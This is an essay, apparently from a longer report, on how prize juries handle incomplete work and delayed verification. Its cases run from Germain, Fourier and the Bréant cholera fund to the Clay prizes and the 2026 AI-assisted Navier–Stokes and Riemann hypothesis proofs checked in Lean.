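Sand sprinkled on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines that stay still. The German physicist Ernst Chladni demonstrated these patterns in Paris, and Napoleon urged the Institute, which had taken over the work of the abolished academies, to offer a prize for explaining them. In 1809 it promised 3,000 francs for a mathematical theory of vibrating elastic surfaces and a comparison of that theory with experiment.

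Lagrange said the problem would require a new branch of mathematics, which seems to have frightened most people off. Poisson was a likely contestant until the Institute elected him a member and he became a judge. Sophie Germain, who had taught herself mathematics, was the only person to enter any of the three rounds, according to the American Physical Society.

In her 1811 entry, Germain supposed that the elastic force at each point of a bent plate is proportional to 1/r + 1/r′, where r and r′ are the radii of the circles that fit the plate's curves in two perpendicular directions. But she made mistakes in deriving an equation of motion from this hypothesis, and the judges replied that she had not established the true equations.

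Lagrange, who was one of the judges, applied his own methods to her hypothesis and obtained

∂²z/∂t² + k²(∂⁴z/∂x⁴ + 2 ∂⁴z/∂x²∂y² + ∂⁴z/∂y⁴) = 0

Here z is the height of the plate at the point (x, y) at time t, and k is a constant that depends on the plate's material and thickness. Another judge, Legendre, urged Germain to consult Lagrange's analysis.

In her 1813 entry she used this equation and compared its predictions with experiments. The judges gave her an honourable mention for the comparison but still thought she had not properly derived the equation from her hypothesis. The University of St Andrews biography records that for the last round she tried again to justify the hypothesis, signed her own name, and extended the theory from flat plates to curved surfaces. The judges gave her the prize in January 1816, although they still found faults in her mathematics.

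Their mixed opinion has held up well. *Elasticity Theory After Germain* credits her with the first valid hypothesis about vibrating plates, and the equation now carries her name and Lagrange's. The chapter adds that much work remained. For example, physicists lacked the right conditions for the free edges of a plate until Gustav Kirchhoff supplied them in 1850, and without them the equation gives inaccurate predictions.

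Repeating the contest worked here because the judges' objections were specific enough for Germain to act on. It also helped that she had no rivals. If a juror had passed Lagrange's result to one of several contestants, the others could fairly have protested.

She still had to wait more than four years after her first entry to win the prize. In 1814, while the contest was open and he was one of its judges, Poisson presented his own theory of elastic plates. He was ineligible for the prize as a member, but presenting the theory could still earn him some of the credit.

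Germain did not attend the award ceremony. APS suggests that she felt the judges did not fully appreciate her work, while Live Science's *Sophie Germain, first woman to win France's prestigious grand mathematics prize* reports that her tickets went missing in the post. Both may be true. The Institute never printed any of her three entries, and she published an expanded version of the last one in 1821.

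### Fourier's prize and the jury's doubts

In 1807 Joseph Fourier sent the Institute a paper on how heat spreads through solid bodies. The examiners recognised its originality but were unconvinced by its methods, according to Cambridge Blog's *Joseph Fourier breaking new ground* (2014). The Institute then made the subject a prize question and asked for a mathematical theory of heat, compared with exact experiments. Fourier, one of two entrants, submitted his old paper with additions in September 1811.

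His method is easiest to see in a thin bar that runs from x = 0 to x = π, with both ends held at temperature zero. The temperature u obeys

∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x²

where k measures how quickly heat spreads in the material. If the temperature along the bar starts out in the shape of the wave sin nx, it keeps this shape and fades in proportion to e^(−kn²t). We can also add solutions together to get new ones. So if we can write the starting temperature as

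b₁ sin x + b₂ sin 2x + b₃ sin 3x + …

we can let each wave fade at its own rate and add up what is left at any later time.

Fourier claimed that smooth waves can add up to any starting temperature, even one that jumps suddenly from hot to cold. Lagrange, one of the five judges, did not believe that they could add up to something with a jump. The other judges were Laplace, Legendre, Étienne-Louis Malus and René Just Haüy. They gave Fourier the prize in January 1812. In their report, the judges accepted his equations as the true ones and called the subject new and important. But they said that the way he derived the equations involved difficulties, and that the way he solved them left something to be desired in generality and even in rigour.

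Later mathematicians upheld the complaint about rigour. Fourier had not proved that his series add up to the functions they were meant to represent. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet gave the first satisfactory proof in 1829, but only for functions with a finite number of jumps and turning points. In the 1870s Paul du Bois-Reymond found a continuous function whose Fourier series fails to converge at some point, so Fourier's claim was also too general.

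But Lagrange was wrong about jumps, because Dirichlet's proof covers them. The doubts about Fourier's equations have not lasted either. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who was not on the prize jury, had attacked the derivation in the 1807 paper. BookOfProofs' *Fourier, Jean Baptiste Joseph* notes that Fourier had not cited Biot's incorrect 1804 paper on heat.

The verdict of 1812 was therefore a good one. By separating the equations from the proof, the judges could reward a discovery without vouching for all the reasoning behind it. A jury in Berlin could have treated d'Alembert's essay the same way.

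The reservations did more harm to publication. After such a mixed report, nobody in Paris moved to print the essay. Fourier published his theory as a book in 1822, and the academy printed the prize essay in two parts in 1824 and 1826, after he had become one of its permanent secretaries. He might have waited longer without that position.

This delay also made the criticism less useful, because mathematicians could not easily compare the judges' objections with an essay they had not seen. If the Institute had printed both in 1812, somebody might have supplied the missing proof sooner.

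### L'Huilier and the closest attempt

Fourier's judges thought he had found the right equations. The Berlin judges of 1786 were less satisfied with their winner, but they had set a question that would have been hard to answer to their satisfaction.

To find the rate at which x² grows, mathematicians of the time increased x by a tiny amount h. The square then grows by 2xh + h². Dividing by h gives 2x + h, and they dropped the h to get 2x. But we can't divide by h if it is zero, and it seems we can drop it only if it is zero. They called h infinitely small, which did not remove the difficulty.

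The Academy asked how so many true theorems could follow from a contradictory assumption. It also asked for a clear and rigorous principle to replace the infinite. Lagrange, who headed the mathematical class in Berlin before moving to Paris, was responsible for the question.

The Academy wrote in its judgement that every entrant had failed to explain where the true theorems came from, and that all had to some degree neglected clarity, simplicity and especially rigour. It did not think it had received a complete answer, but it gave the prize to Simon L'Huilier, a Swiss mathematician, because his essay came closest to what it wanted.

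L'Huilier relied on limits. As h shrinks, 2x + h gets as close to 2x as we like, so we can define the rate of growth as 2x without setting h equal to zero. D'Alembert had already recommended this approach, and L'Huilier's idea of a limit was too narrow, because he did not allow a quantity to cross its limit while approaching it. But the jury had picked the most promising direction, since Augustin-Louis Cauchy made limits the basis of his calculus in 1821 and later mathematicians made his definitions exact.

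The Academy's criticism was less fair to one of the losers, the French military engineer Lazare Carnot. He had argued that the method gives true results because its errors cancel out. This may not be a good explanation, but it attempts what the Academy accused everyone of leaving out. Carnot published a revised version in 1797, which went through several editions and translations.

In the same year Lagrange published his own answer, which tried to build calculus on power series and avoid limits. Cauchy later showed that this could not work for every function. If the Academy had withheld the prize until somebody satisfied Lagrange, it would have waited at least eleven years and might then have rewarded a worse idea than L'Huilier's.

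The announcement also made clear that L'Huilier's medal did not mean the Academy considered the matter closed, so other people still had a reason to work on it.

### The Bréant prize

The French chemist Jean-Robert Bréant left 100,000 francs to the academy in Paris for a cure for cholera. Clara Uzcanga and David Teira describe the rules in *What Evidence for a Cholera Vaccine?*. An entrant could win the whole sum by finding a cure that worked in most cases, by discovering the causes of the disease so that people could remove them and end the epidemics, or by finding an effective way to prevent it. Until someone did, the academy could award the yearly interest of about 5,000 francs for lesser progress against epidemics.

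The large sum attracted many weak entries. An American medical notice, *The Bréant Prize* (1858), reports that the committee had received 153 essays and thought none of them worthy. Two attracted some attention. A surgeon in Smolensk vaccinated all his patients at the start of the epidemic and claimed to save six out of seven. The other entrant, signing himself "Mr. R.", gave doses of calomel, a mercury compound, every few minutes and claimed to cure 80%. An obituary of the English physician *Dr. Joseph Ayre* (1860) says the committee thought his essay the best but refused him the prize because he had not collected enough cases.

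These refusals were right, because doctors would have taken an award of 100,000 francs as an endorsement, and some would have given their patients mercury.

*Prizes Awarded by the Academy of Medicine of Paris, for 1859* reports that only fourteen people competed for the prize that year. The 153 essays may have accumulated over several years, so the lower number doesn't show that the mass refusal had discouraged people. The number of entries also rose during epidemics. The academy received 41 in 1885 and 44 in 1886, when there was cholera in France and Spain, and never more than ten in the years just before and after.

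The most controversial refusal came in 1885. The Spanish physician Jaime Ferrán had developed a cholera vaccine and given it to tens of thousands of people around Valencia. The data he sent to Paris covered seven towns. The academy's reviewer, Gosselin, calculated that 1.4% of the vaccinated had caught cholera, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated.

The comparison was unreliable because rich people were less likely to catch cholera anyway and more likely to have been vaccinated. Ferrán had data from at least 28 towns and did not explain why he had sent data from only seven. People in some towns had received one injection and those in others two, nobody had followed the patients for more than five weeks, and Ferrán kept his method of making the vaccine secret. The jury unanimously refused him the 100,000 francs.

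Ferrán and his supporters accused the academy of rejecting him because he was Spanish, and many Spanish historians have agreed. Uzcanga and Teira examined the academy's archives and found no good evidence for the accusation. Gosselin had kept reading Ferrán's papers after the deadline and repeatedly asked for better data. In 1888 the academy honoured Philipp Hauser, another doctor working in Spain, for his thorough statistics on cholera.

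Their defence is convincing for the main prize but less so for the smaller awards. In 1885 the jury gave three encouragements of 1,500 francs each, all to people with French names, and gave Ferrán nothing. Uzcanga and Teira themselves think it plausible that a Frenchman with the same work would have received at least a mention. The academy honoured Ferrán in 1907 for his cholera research, without saying whether his vaccine had worked.

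A fund with two levels of reward can therefore be unfair in two ways. The rules for the 100,000 francs were strict, and outsiders could argue about whether an entrant had met them, while those for the interest were so loose that the jury could give it to almost anyone. In 1883, for example, the jury rewarded members of an unsuccessful expedition to study cholera in Egypt, apparently for their courage, since one of them had died there.

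The academy also awarded much of the interest for work on other diseases. Of the 54 people who received part of it between 1884 and 1910, only 16 had written directly about cholera. The others worked on subjects such as tuberculosis, tetanus and rabies. Nobody ever won the main sum, but using the interest this way was probably better than leaving it idle. Something similar happened with a later prize. In 1900 the academy offered another 100,000 francs to the first person to communicate with a celestial body other than Mars and get a reply, and the money ended up supporting astronomy (GeoLog, *The prize that failed forward*, 2025).

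### When to refuse

| What the jury did | Cost to entrants | What they learned | How the decision fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed (fluid resistance) | Two more years; d'Alembert left | That they needed experiments, too late to plan for it | Poorly: the essay contained the right kind of equations |
| Repeated (Germain) | More than four years after the first entry | A particular fault each time, and Lagrange's equation | Well, including the remaining doubts |
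| Paid with reservations (Fourier) | About ten years' delay in print | Which parts the jury accepted | Very well |
| Rewarded the closest attempt (L'Huilier) | Little for the winner | That the question was still open | Well, though the criticism was too sweeping |
| Kept the main sum and paid interest (Bréant) | Most received nothing | Often very little | Well for the main sum, unevenly for small awards |

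In this comparison, the juries that paid for incomplete work did better than the one that postponed. The pattern is only suggestive, because these are famous cases and Fourier was an unusually strong entrant. But it fits the harm that a mistaken award would have done. The Berlin Academy would have lost 50 ducats and been mildly embarrassed if it had given d'Alembert his medal for a theory that later turned out to be incomplete, whereas people would have died if the Paris academy had endorsed a false cure for cholera.

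Withholding a prize protects it when the organiser announced the standard in advance and readers can see that the entries fall short. Ayre had too few cases, and anyone could count them. Withholding also helps when the prize attracts many careless entries, because serious people will not want to compete for an award that has gone to one of them.

Good entrants are more likely to drop out if the jury adds a condition after they submit, as the Academy did with d'Alembert, or gives reasons that don't match its question, as the Danish society did when it refused Schopenhauer. They also have more to lose when they have spent years on an entry they can't use elsewhere. D'Alembert was already famous and could publish his essay without the Academy. A less established author might have stopped working on the subject without the jury finding out.

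Entrants are more likely to come back if nobody else would reward the same work. Scientific institutions offered Germain, as a woman, hardly any other way to get her mathematics judged, so her three entries do not prove that the judges treated her well. An organiser who wants to repeat a contest should pay something to the entrants whose work justified another round, send them all the same detailed objections, and let them publish in the meantime. The organiser should also forbid the jurors to publish on the question until the contest is over.

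## Waiting for expert acceptance before paying

The academies usually promised a verdict by a fixed date, even if nobody could tell by then whether the winning answer was right. The organisers of some mathematics prizes instead pay only after a result has stood for a set time and experts have accepted it. Under this rule, called delayed verification, the organiser needs to exercise less judgement because people outside the prize do most of the checking.

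### The Wolfskehl Prize

In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat claimed that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Paul Wolfskehl, a German who trained as a doctor before taking up mathematics, left 100,000 marks for a proof when he died in 1906. The society of sciences in Göttingen published the terms in 1908 and gave mathematicians until September 2007.

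The society would consider only work that had appeared in a journal or was sold by booksellers, not manuscripts written only to win the prize. It would wait at least two years after publication so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad could give their opinions.

These terms did not deter bad proofs. The society counted 621 attempts in the first year. Edmund Landau, a professor at Göttingen, had cards printed on which his students filled in the page and line of the first mistake. An amateur whose manuscript was rejected could still pay to have it printed and try again, because the terms required print but not refereeing. The two-year rule protected the money, since nobody won it with a false proof, but it did not reduce the work of reading the entries.

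Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Within a few months, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the work in May 1995, and Göttingen paid him in June 1997, just after the required two-year wait ended.

The society would have paid for an incomplete proof if it had acted on the announcement. Referees found the gap before publication, and nobody found another error in the two years afterwards. In this case the requirement to publish was enough to prevent the mistake, and the wait after publication was a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

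Wiles received about 75,000 German marks, much less in real terms than Wolfskehl had left, because inflation after the First World War had destroyed most of the fund. Before that, Göttingen had spent some of the interest on visiting lecturers, including Henri Poincaré. As with the Bréant money in Paris, the interest probably did more good than the prize itself for most of the time it was on offer.

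### The Millennium Prize rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. Under its current rules, the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* of September 2018, nobody can enter by sending the institute a proof. The author publishes the proof instead, and the institute follows what mathematicians are discussing, on the assumption that a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable".

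The proof normally has to appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute. The journal needs named editors, a board member who can identify a suitable referee, a published refereeing process and a listing in MathSciNet, the main database of mathematical literature. Clay does not tell authors in advance which journals qualify. It can relax these conditions if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

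The proof must then survive at least two years of "rigorous examination" by the world's mathematicians and gain general acceptance among them. To judge acceptance, Clay may consider the number and quality of independent articles, books and conferences that have discussed the proof, the awards it has won, and any other evidence of consensus.

Articles and conferences about a proof are weaker evidence of acceptance than they seem, because mathematicians also write and meet about proofs they doubt. An award from another body is useful evidence only if its jury checked the proof itself. If each jury waits for the others, the later awards just follow the first jury's decision.

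Once a proof has met these conditions, the institute decides whether to examine it in detail. If it does, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts on the problem. The committee reports to the institute, which decides whether to award the prize. So a jury still judges the proof, but it meets years after the claim, when other people have already looked for mistakes.

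The rules also cover credit. Clay gives "special attention" to whether a solution depended crucially on ideas someone else published earlier, and can mention that person in the citation or give them part of the money. It can divide a prize among several solvers or their heirs. If it can't settle whether a proof is correct, who deserves credit for it or whether an award would be appropriate, it may decide to pay nobody. It can reconsider a refusal if new information emerges, but only after another two years.

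Clay's rules also cover entries that find a fault in the question, a difficulty the Berlin Academy never solved. For most of the problems, a counterexample can win the full prize if it resolves the problem. If it only shows that the problem needs rewording, Clay can pay the author a small sum from other funds and leave the million-dollar prize intact.

The institute is much less open about its reasons. It keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years unless its governing bodies agree to release them, and it doesn't have to explain its decisions to the author. Even the Danish society that refused Schopenhauer a prize gave its reasons. Clay can defend its secrecy on the grounds that the proof and most of the discussion of it are public, so outsiders can judge the result without seeing its files, though they can do this less easily when the dispute is about credit.

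### Perelman's refusal

Clay has awarded one Millennium Prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. This is the claim that a finite three-dimensional space without edges can be stretched into a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman, a mathematician from St Petersburg, posted his proof online in three parts, one in November 2002 and two in 2003.

He used a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982, called Ricci flow. Let g be the rule that gives distances in a space and Ric(g) a measure of how the space curves. The space then changes over time according to

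∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Regions that curve like a sphere shrink. A round three-dimensional sphere of initial radius r₀, for example, stays round as it shrinks, with r² = r₀² − 4t, and vanishes at t = r₀²/4. Hamilton hoped that the flow would smooth out a complicated space until mathematicians could recognise it, much as heat evens out in a metal bar.

However, a thin neck joining two larger parts can pinch off before the rest has become round. Hamilton proposed cutting the neck, capping the ends and letting the flow continue, but he could not show that this would work for every space. Perelman found new quantities that change in only one direction during the flow, used them to limit what the necks could look like, and showed that the cutting would work.

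Perelman never submitted the papers to a journal, and they were so terse that others had to fill in many steps. By 2006 three teams had written detailed accounts. That year Perelman refused the Fields Medal, the most famous award in mathematics. Clay announced his Millennium Prize in March 2010, more than seven years after the first preprint, and he refused that too. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gives the same dates for the proof and the award.

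The wait worked very well for establishing correctness. The teams that wrote out the argument tested it more thoroughly than an ordinary referee would have, and nobody has since found a serious error. The case also shows that a journal doesn't have to vet a prizewinning result if enough experts care about it.

Perelman's complaint was about credit. He told a Russian news agency that he considered the mathematical community's decisions unjust and that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. Clay could reasonably disagree, since many people had known about Ricci flow for twenty years and only Perelman had completed the proof. But Hamilton had found the method and much of the plan. More time would not have settled the disagreement, because by 2006 everybody could read both men's papers and see what each had done, and the dispute was over how much each contribution should count.

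### The claims of 2026

On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced an answer to a second Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe a moving fluid. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup.

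OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that a blowup can happen. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the result as already checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. But outsiders could not repeat the check that day, because OpenAI had described its result on a call with reporters without releasing the proof (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*).

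OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and blows up because of a carefully chosen force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay's official problem description allows this. The description offers four routes to the prize, and the two that involve a blowup permit an outside force. Many people would find a blowup without such a force more interesting, since it would show that the fluid can blow up by itself. But the institute published its description in advance, so it would be unfair to add a condition now, as the Berlin Academy did to d'Alembert.

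OpenAI also said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 11 September in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), writing that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried".

Two more claims came out on 20 November. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. They had not yet released the numerical data that readers needed to check a key step. Alpöge also posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

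The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s with real part greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers stay as close as they possibly can to the best estimate of how many there are below any given number.

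Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. Some news reports mention a written draft of more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he apologised for a joke about that figure, so it is best not to rely on the number.

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted a possible rival online, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a generalisation of the hypothesis, with advice from his former supervisor Brian Conrad at Stanford. Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* treats the manuscript as a competing proof that could win the prize if Clay rejected Alpöge's.

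That is too generous to the manuscript as it stood. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* describes it as an unfinished draft with a reminder on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems. About eight hours after the manuscript went online, its host reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. He did not describe the problems or give an opinion on the proof's strategy.

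Masullo had planned another year of work and more private readers before publishing. He had no reason to hurry under Clay's rules, which give no advantage to an unfinished draft. He and Conrad were responding to the news, and Conrad explained that if they stayed silent, people would conclude that creative mathematics now required AI. Delaying payment until experts accept a result can't prevent rushed work when authors care more about being first or being heard than about the money.

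In December Clay had still not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that discussions were continuing and that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", International Business Times reports.

Reports differ on how Clay's website has classified the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) found it still marked "Unsolved" on 22 November. A later summary in Japanese, Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, reports that Clay had moved it to a list of "Active problems". It also credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019, so it is poor evidence. Even if Clay did change the label, "active" would not mean Clay had accepted the proof.

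### What the computer checked

Experts took one day to certify Alpöge's proof. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important proof usually takes months. The quick check was possible because a proof in Lean consists of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a kernel tests the steps one at a time, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

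People can still test the wrong thing. An author might prove an easier statement that looks like the famous one, slip in an extra assumption, or exploit a bug in the software. The checkers dealt with each possibility separately.

Alpöge used someone else's statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is harmless, because the zeta function has no value there and Lean assigns it one only because a Lean function must return something for every input.

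The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two separate tools compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's files and found them identical. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. He successfully ran the full proof through two kernels written independently of Lean's own, one of which took about 28 minutes on a powerful computer. He also reported that two older checking programs produced no result because they could not handle a construction in the proof.

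Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, and Anthropic's model had also helped write the proof. This would be a worry if he had been the only checker, but he posted the files and instructions, so anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work without Anthropic's software.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had built much of the software involved and had an interest in showing that it works, but their evidence is better than most experts' opinions of a proof because a sceptic can rerun the checks instead of trusting someone's reading.

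Formal verification can be more reliable than general acceptance. In 2021 the Lean community checked a difficult proof for the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, a project that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) counts among the milestones in Lean's history. Scholze had worried because groups studying his theory tended to stop before they reached this proof. Mathematicians could have accepted the theorem for years, each assuming that somebody else had read the proof.

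The September claim is a useful contrast, because Lean gives outsiders no assurance until they have the files. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that researchers still had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in Alpöge's. An organiser who wants to accept formal verification instead of waiting should therefore require entrants to publish everything needed to repeat the verification, and fix the exact formal statement before anyone enters.

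### Understanding and credit

A proof certified by computer may still leave mathematicians without an explanation of why the theorem is true. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said the computer check made it very likely that the proof would satisfy him too, but that he did not yet understand it. In the same article, Bridson expected the way to "real understanding" to be "long and difficult".

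Alpöge was in a similar position. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a kind of differentiation that doesn't exist for whole numbers. Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his warning that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

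Whether this should delay the prize depends on what Clay is paying for. The rules require a complete solution that mathematicians have accepted, and they do not mention understanding. But in its September statement, Clay described the problems as a way to deepen human understanding and hoped that mathematicians would learn from the ideas behind OpenAI's work. If Clay refused to pay for a correct proof because nobody could explain it, it would be putting the prize's purpose above its rules. It would do better to pay under the existing rules and amend them to require a readable explanation for the remaining problems.

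Clay's caution has some merit, though. Until now, mathematicians could hardly accept a long proof unless some of them understood it, so the people who wrote the rules had no reason to ask for both. They might reasonably have meant "general acceptance" to include understanding.

The rules also let Clay reward earlier work that a solution depended on, but they make no provision for people who explain a proof afterwards. This leaves out the teams who wrote out Perelman's argument and anyone who turns 17 million lines of code into something a mathematician can read. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk. If machines make proofs easy to produce, explaining them may become the harder part of the work, and a prize could pay for it separately.

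Lean is even less useful for assigning credit, because it confirms that a conclusion follows but doesn't record who had the idea. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Under Clay's rules only people can win, so the institute has to decide whether someone who chose the approach and directed the model counts as the solver. The rules don't forbid powerful tools or specify how much of the thinking a winner has to do.

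The dispute over Navier–Stokes is worse because the parties disagree about what happened. Buckmaster and Alpöge released results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, including drafts they kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the work before its public release. It also said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training.

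Nobody outside the company can check this without its records. The evidence about credit in Perelman's case was in published papers, but much of the evidence in these cases is in private conversations with AI systems and in companies' logs, which Clay's two-year wait alone will not make public. An organiser who expects this kind of dispute could require entrants to preserve these records and show them to the jury.

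So far, formal verification has shortened only the work of establishing that a proof is correct, and it hasn't moved Alpöge's payment to an earlier date. Clay's two-year wait begins when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof, and by December none had published a full account. If a journal published one in January 2027, Clay could not pay before January 2029. If Clay relaxed its conditions and counted the posting on Alpöge's website as publication, the earliest date would be 20 November 2028.

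### When waiting is worth the delay

Waiting protects an organiser from paying for a mistake. King Oscar II of Sweden paid for one because the jury for his mathematics prize made the award too early. The length of the wait should depend on how quickly experts find mistakes.

| Claimed proof | Time until somebody reported a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | About eight hours |
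| Atiyah's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2018 | About a day |
| Wiles's first proof of Fermat's theorem, 1993 | A few months |
| Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, 1879 | Eleven years |

Atiyah was one of the most distinguished mathematicians alive, and his proof was only five pages long. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it incorrect or at best far from complete. Alfred Kempe claimed to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. His argument satisfied other mathematicians until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890, so it would easily have passed Clay's two-year test. Lean would have caught the flaw at once, because its kernel would not have accepted any version of the false step.

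We can't tell from four famous cases how long mistakes usually last, and these cases exclude any mistakes that nobody has found. But they suggest that most of the benefit of waiting comes early, when many experts are reading a proof closely. The second year is useful mainly for proofs that take that long to read.

We can make the benefit more precise. Suppose that a winning entry has a probability p of being wrong, that experts will find the mistake during the wait with probability d if there is one, and that they never reject a correct entry. If the entry survives, the probability that it is wrong is

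p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. If experts find nine in ten mistakes, an entry that survives the wait has about a 2% chance of being wrong. If they find one in ten, the chance is still about 18%, so the organiser has delayed the prize for little benefit. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the length of the wait matters less than whether experts can recognise a mistake.

The delay itself does little harm to a salaried mathematician. At an interest rate of 5%, a million dollars paid in two years is worth about $907,000 today, and a million paid in seven years is worth about $711,000. Delay matters more to somebody like Sophie Germain, who had no post and needed recognition to get her work read. A prize that arrives seven years late may come after an early-career winner has left the field.

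The prize money hardly matters to a large company. Anthropic's shares began trading in the week of Alpöge's announcement, when the company raised a reported $81 billion. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation. Whatever the reason, a firm in that position gets most of the benefit of a famous result on the day it claims it. Clay's waiting period still keeps the institute from endorsing a claim too soon, but such a firm won't check its work more carefully before an announcement just because it might lose a million dollars.

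Waiting also fails if the experts don't reach agreement. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted a long proof of the abc conjecture, an important claim about whole numbers. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that one step could not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him, and a journal published the proof in 2021. It has now been in print for more than two years, and a small group of mathematicians defends it, but most do not accept it. Clay was right to require acceptance as well as publication and a two-year wait.

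Mathematicians nearly always agree in the end, because they share a standard of proof and one clear mistake can invalidate an argument. Experiments often bring physicists to agreement too, but may take longer to persuade people. If the Paris academy had waited for general acceptance before paying Fresnel, he would probably never have received his prize, because leading physicists still defended the particle theory of light when he died in 1827.

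Waiting helps least with questions that can only be argued about. If the Berlin Academy had printed the essays by Mendelssohn and Kant in 1764 and waited two years before choosing a winner, it would have heard more opinions about them but learned no new facts. If it had waited twenty years, Kant would have been famous, and a jury that relied on expert opinion would have had trouble ignoring his fame.

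## Correcting a verdict after the award

An organiser who pays before experts have had time to object needs a way to handle later objections. King Oscar's jury had none and had to improvise when the winner reported that his paper was wrong.

### King Oscar's prize

The Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler organised the competition for the king's sixtieth birthday, 21 January 1889. He also wanted to promote *Acta Mathematica*, the journal he had founded, which would publish the winning paper. He formed the jury with two older and more famous mathematicians, Karl Weierstrass in Berlin and Charles Hermite in Paris. *Poincare and the Three Body Problem* (Barrow-Green, 1993) uses their letters to reconstruct what followed.

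The jurors set four questions and also let entrants choose their own subject. The winner would receive a gold medal and 2,500 crowns, a little over a third of Mittag-Leffler's yearly salary as a professor. Henri Poincaré chose Weierstrass's question, on how any number of bodies move under their mutual gravity. He misread the rules on anonymity and enclosed a signed letter instead of a sealed envelope, though the jurors would have recognised his handwriting anyway.

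Within two weeks of the June 1888 deadline, Mittag-Leffler thought only three of the twelve entries were worth considering. The jury soon agreed on Poincaré but took much longer to understand his paper. Hermite complained that Poincaré left gaps for others to fill, and that when a colleague asked him to explain a point, he would just answer that it was so. Mittag-Leffler wrote to Poincaré for explanations, and Poincaré sent 93 pages of notes. This made Weierstrass uneasy, because in Germany a prize essay had to be published exactly as submitted.

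The jurors might have rejected a paper with such gaps from an unknown author. But they knew Poincaré had written this one, and probably assumed he could fill the gaps.

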